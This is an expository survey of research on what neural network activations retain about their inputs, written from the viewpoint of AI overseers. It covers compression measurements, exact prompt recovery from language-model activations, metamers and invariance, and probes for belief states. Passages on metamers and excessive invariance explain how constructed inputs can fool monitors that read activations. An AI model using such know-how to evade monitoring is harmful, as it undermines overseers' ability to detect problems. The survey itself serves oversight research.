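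One of their experiments comes closer than the others to an overseer's question. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the answer and 70 were irrelevant, and measured information about each group separately. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while the network was still learning the relevant ones. Information about the whole input showed no compression phase, so a chart of the total would not have shown this fall. The calculation assumed a fixed amount of noise, so the result shows that the layer came to respond less strongly to the irrelevant inputs. An overseer reading the activations without that noise might still have recovered some information about those inputs.

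*Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) recounts how Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby disputed the criticism on the public website where the conference reviewed papers. In a reply headed "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", they accused the critics of estimating mutual information incorrectly and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression in ReLU layers. Another team later tested the disputed example with its own estimator and found both phases.

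### Clustering

If the true information was constant, the binned measurements must have reflected something else. Goldfeld and colleagues identified it by training networks that added a small random number to every hidden activation, both in training and in use. In such a network I(X;Z) is finite and can fall, because later layers receive only the noisy values. Small amounts of noise did little harm to accuracy. On MNIST, a network without noise and one with noise of standard deviation 0.05 each made about 50 errors.

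In a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network, information in the fifth layer rose until about epoch 28 and began to drop around epoch 80. Plots of the activations showed that it dropped because inputs with the same label were gathering into tight clusters. Once two inputs were closer together than the noise, later layers could no longer reliably tell them apart. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a constraint that kept the weights from growing, the clusters didn't form, the compression disappeared, and accuracy on new examples rose from 97 to 98 per cent.

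Clustering doesn't require tanh. Goldfeld and colleagues also found compression in a linear version of the network, and built a small example of it with a variant of ReLU. Clustering also doesn't always show up as compression. When the noise is larger, inputs of the same class are already indistinguishable at the start, so the measured information rises as the classes move apart.

They showed that in networks without noise, the binned estimate tracks the same clustering. This makes the 2017 result more interesting to an overseer than the phrase "binning artefact" suggests. As a cluster tightens, the differences in activations between inputs with the same label shrink, such as those between X-rays of the same disease taken on different scanners. The information about which scanner was used remains but becomes harder to read, and adding noise to the activations or rounding them off may then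 erase it.

Goldfeld and colleagues got a very different result from a larger network, a convolutional network (a type designed for images) trained on MNIST. They recorded only whether each activation was positive, yet nearly all of the 10,000 test images had different records at every stage of training. Distances between activations showed that images still clustered by digit in the later layers. A layer with many units can therefore bring images of the same digit closer together and still give each image its own pattern.

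### Other estimators, other answers

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) argued in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* that the ReLU results had a measurement problem too. The largest activations in a ReLU network can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. If one set of bins covers the whole range, a layer's small activations may all fall in the lowest bin. The layer will then seem to gain information merely because its activations grow.

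To fix this, they chose new bins for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. Doubling all of a layer's activations then leaves the estimate unchanged. They trained 50 ReLU networks on the 2017 task, identical except for their random starting weights. Some compressed, some only gained information, and some hardly changed. On average the information stayed roughly level. Networks with several other activation functions that, unlike tanh, don't flatten out at both ends did compress on average.

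Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, had the clearest effect and made ReLU networks compress strongly. The bins used to measure compression adjust to overall scale, so a general shrinking of the activations can't explain this. An engineer might routinely use weight decay without thinking about oversight, so it matters if it reduces how much can be learned about an input from a layer. But these networks had hidden layers of 3 to 10 units, and Chelombiev and colleagues didn't measure whether any particular fact about the input was lost. Only compression in the output layer was correlated with how accurately the networks generalised.

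Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, tried to avoid estimating entropy from samples. They used a formula from statistical physics that gives the entropy of very wide layers, provided the weight matrices stay close to random in a particular sense. To meet this condition, they let training change only part of each matrix. The method works for much larger networks than binning does, but they used artificial data, and their calculation assumed a small amount of noise that the networks didn't have. They concluded that the relationship between compression and generalisation "remains elusive".

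*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) lists studies of compression in a table with 20 entries. Six reported compression, five reported none and nine had mixed results. The studies used different networks, data and estimators, so they did not all address the same question. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020), one of the six, reported compression in a modern convolutional network with skip connections, using an estimator that itself relies on trained networks.

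Geiger shows how much bin size can matter using an imaginary layer that sorts 512 inputs into four equal clusters, one for each class. The same activations give an estimate of 9 bits when the bins are so small that every input has its own, 2 bits when each cluster has its own bin, and zero when all four clusters fall into the same bin. He concluded that most of the reported compression was compatible with activations shrinking or clustering, and that a loss of information in the strict sense could often be ruled out. He also judged the evidence that compression causes generalisation to be weaker than the evidence against it.

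### Exact measurement in rounded networks

Lorenzen and colleagues measured compression without an estimator. They trained networks that rounded every activation to one of 256 values (8 bits) before passing it on. Because this rounding was part of the network's own computation during training, two inputs whose activations in a layer rounded to the same values became identical to every later layer. The network could therefore lose information, and counting gave the exact amount lost.

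On the 2017 task, the output layer compressed in both tanh and ReLU networks. The only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh networks. These results partly supported both sides, because the compression in tanh networks was not purely an artefact of binning the activations afterwards, but it was not a general feature of training either.

The results on MNIST are more relevant to larger models. Lorenzen and colleagues found a small amount of compression in a ReLU network with a layer of just two units, which was only about 90 per cent accurate. With wider layers, accuracy rose above 95 per cent, and the measured information stayed at its maximum throughout training in every layer except the last. Even with activations rounded to 8 bits, these wider networks gave every image its own pattern of activations. At the 32-bit precision of ordinary training, even the small networks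 lost almost no information.

*Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) used trained encoders to reduce the inputs and the activations to four numbers each, which made it manageable to estimate mutual information in a larger classifier with noise in its layers. It found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of times the estimate rose and fell seemed to vary from layer to layer. The method has a weakness for overseers, because the encoder may discard a rare or subtle fact when it reduces an image to four numbers, before anyone has measured what the network does with that fact.

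### Compression in language models

The networks in this dispute were mostly small classifiers. Large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), differ in ways that could matter. They use skip connections, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes tend to inhibit compression. Their possible inputs are also too varied for anyone to count them all.

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the information plane to these models using the soft-entropy estimator.

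1. Scale each token's activations at a given layer to length 1, so that only their direction matters.
2. Pick 100 random directions and measure how closely the activations point along each one.
3. Turn these similarities into 100 probabilities that sum to 1. This is a soft version of putting the token in one of 100 bins.
4. Average the probabilities over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result.
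5. Do the same for each group of tokens that share a label, and average the groups' entropies according to their size. The difference between the overall entropy and this average is the estimated information about the label.

Conklin and colleagues average the result over all layers and divide by the largest possible entropy, log₂ 100 or 6.64 bits.

The natural label for information about the input would be the whole preceding text, but most long passages occur only once. They therefore used back-off, a shortcut from older language models that groups tokens by only the last one, two, three or four tokens of context. To measure information about the output, they grouped tokens by the same number of following tokens.

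Conklin and colleagues used 10,000 samples of web text to track changes during training in OLMo2, a family of models whose developers released many copies saved along the way. In the 7-billion-weight model, information about both the input and the output rose at first. Then, as the loss began to level off, information about the input fell and the ratio of output information to input information moved towards 1, which they treat as optimal compression. The 32-billion-weight model did much the same. The 1-billion-weight model showed the same initial rise but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from a ratio of 1. But size isn't the only factor. In Pythia, an older family trained on much less text, the 1.4-billion-weight model compressed while the 6.9-billion-weight model was still gaining information late in training.

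The two phases also appeared on two other datasets and with 50 reference directions instead of 100, so the pattern is fairly stable for this estimator. But it may not mean that the models forget information. Across all the finished models Conklin and colleagues examined, the highest estimate of information about the current token was 0.15 on their scale, or about 1 bit. Identifying one of a thousand equally likely words takes about 10 bits, which is more than the estimator can register. So someone might be able to recover the exact prompt from activations that score low. Conklin and colleagues present the estimates as useful for comparing models, not as true entropies.

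The score can even fall because a model represents more. Suppose the model learns to distinguish river banks from financial ones, and its activations for the word "bank" become more varied. They now spread over more of the 100 directions and overlap more with the activations for other words. The estimated information about the token falls, though a good reader might still identify "bank" every time.

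"Optimal" also needs some care, because computing the true bottleneck limit was impractical for these models. Conklin and colleagues instead used the line on which information about the input equals information about the output. This is a valid limit if the input label includes everything that the activations depend on, but with back-off the label leaves out earlier text that also affects them. Rare groups are also a problem, because if every four-token sequence occurred only once, each group would contain a single token and the two estimates would be equal whatever the model had learned. The results for one or two tokens of context are less affected by this.

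In the part of the study most relevant to oversight, Conklin and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that raters preferred and one that they rejected, and estimated how much information the activations carried about which answer was preferred. Across 47 models, this preference information had a correlation of 0.76 with the average score on six benchmarks, compared with 0.52 for the ratio of output to input information.

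This doesn't show that preference information causes good performance. Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred answers were often more relevant or correct, so a capable model may distinguish them simply because it can tell right answers from wrong ones. Preferred answers may also differ in style, which the estimator would detect.

Still, the comparison shows that a model can gain information about one particular thing while its total information hardly changes. In the Llama family, models further trained to follow instructions and give preferred answers consistently had more information about preferences than their earlier versions, with little change in information about the input. In the Gemma family, the gain was clear only for the newest release.

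### From total information to a named property

Most of these studies tracked information about the whole input. If an oversight property M is a fact about the input, then anyone who knew the input would know M, so

H(M|Z) ≤ H(X|Z)

In the 2017 task, a layer that truly kept 11.9 of the 12 bits could be missing at most 0.1 bits about any property. But a layer that kept 11 bits could have lost a yes-or-no property completely, and one that kept only 6 could still have all of it. The total therefore shows whether a property was kept only when almost nothing is missing, or when the total is less than the property's entropy, H(M), which means some of the property must be lost.

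The estimators also differ in what a fall would mean.

| Method | What a fall shows | What follows for a named property |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bins, or noise assumed only for the calculation | More inputs lie close together on the chosen scale | It may be harder to read, but a finer reader might recover it |
| Bins that adapt to each layer | The pattern of activations has become less varied, whatever its overall scale | The same, but growth or shrinkage of the whole layer is not to blame |
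| Noise that is part of the network | Later layers really have less to go on | It may be partly or wholly lost, depending on which inputs have merged |
| Exact counting in a rounded network | Some inputs now have identical activations | It is partly lost if inputs that differ in it have merged |
| Soft entropy | Directions depend less on the chosen label, at a coarse resolution | If the label is the property itself, it is harder to read from direction alone |

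Even a maximum score doesn't guarantee that overseers can read facts about new images from the activations. Lorenzen and colleagues found that every image had its own pattern of activations, so every fact about those images was still present. But the only guaranteed way to read such a fact is to look it up in a table that lists each image's pattern, and the table doesn't cover new images.

It is better to measure I(M;Z) directly, as Conklin and colleagues did for preferences. The data processing inequality implies that binning can't add information about M, so with enough data a binned estimate is a lower limit on the information about M that the layer carries. With fine bins and little data, the estimate is too high instead. If each of the 4,096 inputs has its own bin, the estimate equals H(M) for any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss. Testing a probe on fresh examples avoids this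 error.

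## Reconstructing inputs and finding inputs a network confuses

Two kinds of test avoid most of the trouble with estimating mutual information. One is to rebuild the input from the activations. If that works, the activations contained the information. The other is to look for clearly different inputs that produce nearly the same activations, because it will be hard in practice to tell from the activations which input produced them. Researchers have rebuilt the exact prompts given to language models and found image networks that respond similarly to a photograph and a patch of noise.

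### Why different prompts give different activations

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers. They turn each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, and every layer updates each list using only the lists at the same and earlier positions. Only the list at the last position depends on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from that list.

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different lists, even though the list has a fixed length and a prompt may have thousands of tokens. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. The proof has five steps.

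1. Fix two prompts, s and s′, and treat the model's weights θ as the variable. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between the two last-position lists. The prompts collide if h(θ) = 0.
2. Every component of the model is an analytic function of the weights, which roughly means that a power series describes it near any point. Combining analytic functions gives another analytic function, so h is analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper, which has no area.
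3. h isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights by hand that separate the prompts. For example, one part of the model can copy the first token that differs to the last position.
4. Training starts from random weights. If their distribution has a density, as a Gaussian does, the chance of landing in a set of measure zero is zero. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all pairs at once.
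5. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights but, outside another set of measure zero, can't flatten it. The weights therefore still have a density after any finite number of steps, and the chance of a collision remains zero.

The proof requires analytic activation functions, such as tanh, so it excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero. It also treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer, but notes that the proof does not cover clipping and low-precision updates, both common in training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a further extension to the model's output probabilities.

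If the activations Z identify the prompt, then H(M|Z) = 0 for every fact M that follows from the prompt, so in the strict sense the model never erases a fact about its prompt. This has very little to do with what its training rewarded, because Step 4 applies equally to an untrained model with random weights. Injectivity therefore can't show that a model has learned to represent anything.

### Recovering the prompt

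Nikolaou and colleagues checked the result at ordinary precision by comparing the last-position activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They counted a pair as a collision if its activations were within a millionth of each other, and found no collisions in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. The team then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each and compared all the results. They found no collisions in this test either, which covered more than 343 billion pairs for each of two models.

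They also recovered prompts exactly, using an algorithm called SIPIT that works from left to right. The activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so once the algorithm has the earlier tokens, it can guess the next one, run the model and check whether the activations match. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens given to GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took about 65 minutes.

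SIPIT uses the activations at every position, so it has to find only one unknown token at a time. The theorem implies that the activations at the last position alone would be enough to identify the input, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of doing this to future work. The algorithm also needs the model's weights, because it tests its guesses by running the model on them.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied what happens when such a search fails. Their method also works from left to right on GPT-2 Small, but it first adjusts a continuous list of numbers until the model's activations match the target, then looks for a real token nearby. It recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5 per cent with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. They credit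 the longer candidate list, but 2,000 steps with the shorter list reached about 84 per cent in another test, so both changes probably helped.

Most of the errors were on very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma. These have many close neighbours in the model's table of token vectors, so a small error in the search can lead to the wrong one. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover. The method can also detect its own mistakes without the original text, because a wrong token produces a large mismatch when the model runs on it. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT was about 47 times faster than the more accurate version of this method and recovered everything, so the failures came from the search and not from missing information.

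Both groups conclude that stored activations need the same privacy protection as the text itself.

### How close different prompts can get

Activations can differ and still be too close for an overseer to separate. Von Strauss gives a condition under which rounding is safe. Suppose the closest two prompts in a set are a distance m apart, and each list has d numbers. Rounding to a grid with spacing δ moves each number by at most δ/2, and so moves the whole list by at most √d·δ/2. Two lists can't meet if

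δ < m / √d

Von Strauss tested Llama and Qwen models on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts, and found no collisions in the ordinary 16-bit activations or after rounding them to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits made 1,713 pairs collide in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, and the distances between prompts even grew. The two results are compatible because a model with rounded weights still computes finely graded activations, whereas rounding the activations removes the small differences between them.

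Some prompts produce nearly identical last-position lists even without extra rounding. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a sequence with a copy that repeats its last token once more. It proves that the two lists become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, if positional information fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, about 50 repeated digits brought the difference close to the limit of the number format's precision.

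A unit that averages the digits in a prompt shows the effect. For 600 ones it gives 1, and for 599 ones and a zero it gives 0.9983. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, both numbers round to 1. Barbero and colleagues saw a similar failure when they asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in zero. At around 300 digits, it began to answer "one". They couldn't inspect that model's activations, so the link between this effect and the error is an inference. In Gemma, adding a comma after every third digit kept the activations well apart.

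An overseer looking for one odd entry in a long, repetitive record may therefore do better to read the activations at that entry's position than those at the end of the prompt.

### Rebuilding what each layer of an image network receives

The injectivity proof doesn't cover image networks, because many of them use ReLU and their inputs vary almost continuously. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how much information about the input each layer loses in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

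A convolutional layer applies the same filters to one small patch of its input at a time. For each layer, Spiridonov and colleagues took one patch from each of 40,000 images, recorded the layer's output and fitted a linear decoder to rebuild the patch. They tested the decoder on patches from 8,000 other images, using the score

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the average patch. Spiridonov and colleagues compared layers with filters wider than one pixel. In seven of the nine networks, the first such layer scored about 1.0 and the last scored 0.1 to 0.4. In the other two, the last such layer scored 0.66 (MobileNetV2) and 0.79 (EfficientNet-B0).

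To find out how much of this loss came from training, they replaced each layer's weights with random ones, kept the same patches and fitted a new decoder. They tested the nine networks and four more trained on smaller images. The trained score minus the random score, averaged over a network's layers, ranged from −0.103 to +0.039 and was negative in 10 of the 13 networks. So learned weights usually made a layer's input slightly harder to rebuild, but random weights also lost much of the input. The number of independent ways the patches varied, relative to the layer's number of outputs, was a better predictor of the loss.

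A small average effect can result from larger effects in opposite directions. In SqueezeNet, learned weights raised the score by 0.167 in the layers that reduce the number of channels and lowered it by 0.130 in the layers with wider filters.

The comparison also tests only one layer's weights, because the patches come from the trained network in both cases. If training has removed detail in earlier layers, neither decoder can reveal the loss. This probably explains why ResNet18's last layer scored 0.93 when the network had learned to sort images into 10 classes but only 0.49 when it had learned 100. The average gap across layers was almost the same with random weights, so the difference came from the layers' inputs. A high score in a deep layer may only mean that little detail reached it.

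Another weakness of the score, for an overseer, is that it gives most weight to whatever varies most. A faint mark on an X-ray hardly affects the variance of a patch, so a decoder can miss it and still score close to 1. A linear decoder also understates what a stronger one could recover. Larger decoders did better in narrow layers, though they changed the sign of the difference between trained and random weights in only 2 of 20 cases.

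### Different images with the same output

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that can be run backwards to recover the exact image from its output. The output contains as many numbers as the image. The first 1,000 are scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the rest don't affect the classification.

Running the network backwards on the class scores from one image and the ignored numbers from another produced an image that looked like the second but had exactly the same class probabilities as the first. This method could pair almost any image with any set of class scores. The network was otherwise an ordinary classifier, with an error rate of 29.5 per cent, compared with 30.4 per cent for ResNet18. A gradient search found images of this kind for ResNet152, a standard network, though the scores matched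 only approximately.

Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance: the output stays the same when the object in the image changes. They attribute it to log loss, which does not train a network to use all the evidence for a class once some of it is enough. The combined images are also unlike anything in the training set, so the loss does not constrain the network's output on them.

The reversible network keeps all the evidence in the ignored numbers, which don't affect its output. On an artificial task with two classes, Jacobsen and colleagues could change an input's true class without changing the output, but a second classifier that read only the ignored numbers didn't have the same weakness. An overseer would miss the change by watching only the output, but could catch it with a suitable tool for reading the full list of numbers.

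Their remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the class from the ignored numbers, and to train the network to make that classifier fail. This pushes evidence about the class into the scores, but it doesn't do the same for properties unrelated to the class. Another common remedy, training classifiers to withstand small malicious changes, can make matters worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained this way were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that altered the true class.

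### Metamers

In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for neural networks. They recorded a network's activations for a natural image at a chosen layer, then adjusted random noise until it produced matching activations. They accepted the result as a metamer only if its activations matched the natural image's far more closely than those of random pairs of natural images match each other, and the network put it in the same class as the natural image.

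People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised many made from early layers, but did little better than chance on those from the deepest layers, many of which looked like noise. The same happened with networks trained without labels, and with two speech networks, where people had to identify the spoken word in each metamer.

These results are a problem for a monitor that reads late activations to detect strange inputs, because a metamer can look like noise and still produce nearly the same activations as an ordinary photograph. But someone has to construct the metamer. Its activations also don't exactly match the photograph's, so a more sensitive monitor might detect the difference. The experiment doesn't show that the network confuses natural images with each other.

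How well people recognised a network's metamers closely tracked how well other networks recognised them. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores some differences that the task doesn't require it to ignore, and that these differences vary between networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, since images that matched several networks at once were easier to recognise. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which applies the method to networks for graph data, reports that training networks to resist malicious changes to their inputs helped most in the original study but didn't close the gap between networks and people.

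### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

If two networks discard different information, comparing them can help reveal what one of them has lost. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) uses this idea to test CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. Many systems that answer questions about images rely on CLIP's image encoder. The study searched two large collections for pairs of images that CLIP represented almost identically but that DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, clearly separated. Each pair had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

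The pairs contain natural images, and the differences are often obvious, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7 per cent of the questions about the images correctly. Models had to answer correctly for both images in a pair, which random guessing would achieve 25 per cent of the time. Only two of the systems tested, GPT-4V and Gemini, did better than that. Captions seldom mention which way a dog is facing, so CLIP's training objective may have done little to reward encoding it. Because the search selected pairs that CLIP confuses, the scores don't measure how common such pairs are.

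Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, found that CLIP's encoder had in many cases kept these details. The encoder produces one summary vector for the whole image and 576 more for its parts. CLIP compares only the summary vector with the caption. LLaVA-1.5, a language model that answers questions about images, uses the same encoder, unchanged, but reads the vectors for the parts. Li and colleagues tested both models on pairs of photographs that differ in whether one object is to the left or right of another.

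| Reader | What it reads | Single images correct | Both images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Summary vector | 49.0% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vectors for the parts | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained by Li and colleagues | Vectors for the parts | 84.5% | 68.9% |
| The same, but given only the summary | Summary vector | 44.2% | 8.7% |
| Random guessing | Nothing | 50.0% | 25.0% |

CLIP scores far below chance on pairs because it usually gives the same answer for both images, so it gets only one right. The last two LLaVA results suggest that the missing detail is in the vectors for the parts, since a capable language model could tell left from right when it had those vectors but not when it had only the summary. An overseer who tested only the summary would wrongly report that the encoder had lost that detail.

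That explanation doesn't cover every failure. On the pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, the best model that used the vectors for the parts got half of them right, while CLIP got 14 per cent. For the other half, the detail may be missing from those vectors too, or the language model may be unable to use it.

Retraining can improve the encoder itself. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that its retrained models score higher on average on these visual patterns than both the original CLIP models and models retrained with an earlier method. But in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), a new method averaged only 24.2 per cent on one of the larger CLIP models. The paper also cautions that this version of the test has only 15 pairs for each kind of detail, so a single pair changes a score by 6.67 points. The small number of pairs also weakens the claim in *Eyes Wide Shut?* that larger CLIP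 models improve on only two of the nine kinds.

### What exact recovery leaves open

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a probe's failure on a language model can't be due to missing information. This is right for facts about the prompt, if the probe has the exact activations. It is also compatible with the compression that Conklin and colleagues measured in language models. Their estimator registers only the rough direction of the activations, while SIPIT checks for a close match with activations it has computed itself. Prompts can therefore move closer together by the estimator's measure while SIPIT can still distinguish them.

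Von Strauss followed a small GPT-2 model through training and found no steady change in the distance between its hardest-to-separate prompts, relative to activation size. That doesn't rule out compression, because easier-to-separate prompts could still have moved closer together.

The more serious limit for oversight is that identifying the prompt doesn't reveal what the model has inferred from it. Suppose the prompt contains the product of two large primes. Activations that identify the prompt determine the two primes, so H(M|Z) = 0. But someone who recovers the prompt still has to factor the number, and hasn't learned whether the model factored it.

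The overseer usually has the prompt already, but may want to know whether the model has detected a dangerous dose in a prescription it contains. A powerful enough reader could recover the prescription from the activations and detect the danger itself, even if the model never had. A model with random weights is a useful check because its activations also identify the prompt. If the reader finds the danger just as easily from the random model's activations, its success on the trained model is no evidence that the trained model detected anything.

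## Experiments in synthetic worlds where the hidden state is known

Researchers can check what a model has inferred from its input only if they already know the right answer. With synthetic data they do, because they write the rules of a small world and generate sequences from it. They then train a model to predict each next token and try to read the world's hidden state from the activations. The most interesting cases for oversight are when part of the hidden state doesn't affect the next token, so keeping it doesn't immediately help the model predict.

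### Belief states

Imagine a source that endlessly repeats three steps: it emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point can't be sure which step comes next. The reader's belief state is the probability of each hidden step given the tokens so far. When a token x arrives, Bayes' rule updates it:

new belief in step j ∝ Σᵢ (old belief in step i) × P(x, then step j | step i)

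| Tokens seen | Belief that the next step is 0, 1 or random | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, then 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the second row, it is equally likely that the 1 was fixed and the 0 random, or the reverse. The next two tokens are 0 and 1 in the first case, and 1 and a random bit in the second. A 0 two steps ahead can therefore occur only in the second case, and then only half the time, so its overall probability is one quarter.

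A loss that scores only the next token lets a network merge all three histories, because they have the same best output. But if the next token is a 1, the reader who had seen "01" knows that a 0 must follow, while the reader who had seen "10" can't predict the bit after it. A recurrent network carries forward a fixed-size summary and can't reread earlier tokens, so it has to keep these histories apart or it will predict badly one step later.

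In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) note that next-token training doesn't guarantee a belief state in the final layer at each position, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens and work out what it needs later. They add a second objective, which is to predict the next position's final-layer activations from the current ones and the next token. A model that met both objectives perfectly would have a belief state at every position, because its activations would be enough to predict a token, update the activations and repeat to the end of the sequence. Ordinary training includes only next-token prediction, so whether it produces belief states is an empirical question.

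### Belief states in a small transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained four-layer transformers on sequences from sources of this kind. They calculated the correct belief state for every possible input of up to ten tokens and used linear regression to predict it from the activations.

The first source that Shai and colleagues used, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief about the current state is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that an observer can reach by reading the source's output form a fractal, and the regression recovered this fractal from the final layer's 64 activations. The fit improved gradually during training and collapsed when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. In Mess3, though, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so a network that predicts well has to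 keep that information.

The second source is a better test. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A reader who doesn't know where each group of three begins can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these belief states. They closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95), and matched the distances between the next-token probabilities much less closely (0.31). The network had kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction.

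The 0.95 partly reflects the method, because the regression was fitted to reproduce the beliefs and used the activations of all the layers at once, which gave it several times more inputs than a single layer would have. But the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved, so an untrained network's activations would not have fit the beliefs as well.

The beliefs could not be read from any single layer. This makes sense for the final layer, which is used only to predict the next token. But an overseer who fitted linear probes to one layer at a time would have missed distinctions that the network as a whole had kept.

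A network can also predict well without representing beliefs in a form that linear regression can recover. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, which solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

### Three routes by which training can preserve a fact

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) ask how training on next tokens can produce such features. They call a feature useless at a position if an optimal predictor of the next token doesn't need it there. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, can reach the activations at that position by three routes.

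- **Direct learning.** The error on the next token rewards whatever helps to predict it.
- **Pre-caching.** Later positions can read the current activations through attention, so errors on later tokens reward the model for preparing something useful now.
- **Circuit sharing.** The model uses the same weights at every position. If it learns to compute a feature where the feature is useful, it may compute it everywhere else too.

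Rofin and colleagues separate the routes by calculating the gradient twice, once normally and once treating the activations at the chosen position as fixed. The difference between the two gradients is the direct part for the next token's loss and the pre-cached part for the losses of all later tokens. The gradient that remains with the activations fixed is the shared part. The three parts add up exactly to the whole gradient.

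They also trained small models with pre-caching, circuit sharing or both blocked. To block pre-caching, they stopped errors on later tokens from changing earlier activations. To block circuit sharing, they used separate weights for the first and second halves of each sequence. In one task, the first ten tokens were random and the next ten repeated whichever token had been most common among them. A running count of the tokens can't help predict the random ones, but it is essential from the eleventh token on. During the random part, probes for the most common token so far did worst when both pre-caching and circuit sharing were blocked, and restoring either one helped.

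In a harder task, the answer was the token that had most often followed an A. One layer has to mark the tokens that come after an A so that the next layer can count them. Models without pre-caching got the first answer right only 76 per cent of the time, compared with at least 99 per cent for the others. The marks are useless at the positions where the model makes them, so direct learning alone never rewards making them.

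All three routes start from an error in predicting some token, so none of them systematically preserves a fact that never helps to predict any token. Such a fact may still survive by accident or because nothing removes it.

### The Othello board

Othello is a richer world, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed the moves as squares, such as D3, and included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Even so, over 99 per cent of the model's predicted moves were legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

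Li's team recovered the full board from the activations with nonlinear probes. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself rather than read it from the activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues answered that objection later in 2023 by showing that linear probes could also recover the board, as long as they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the current player's viewpoint rather than black or white.

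A disc's colour depends on whether it is "mine or yours" and on whose turn it is, and a linear reader can't combine these two bits, as in the scrambled-bit example. An overseer who tested only for black and white might have concluded that the model didn't represent the board.

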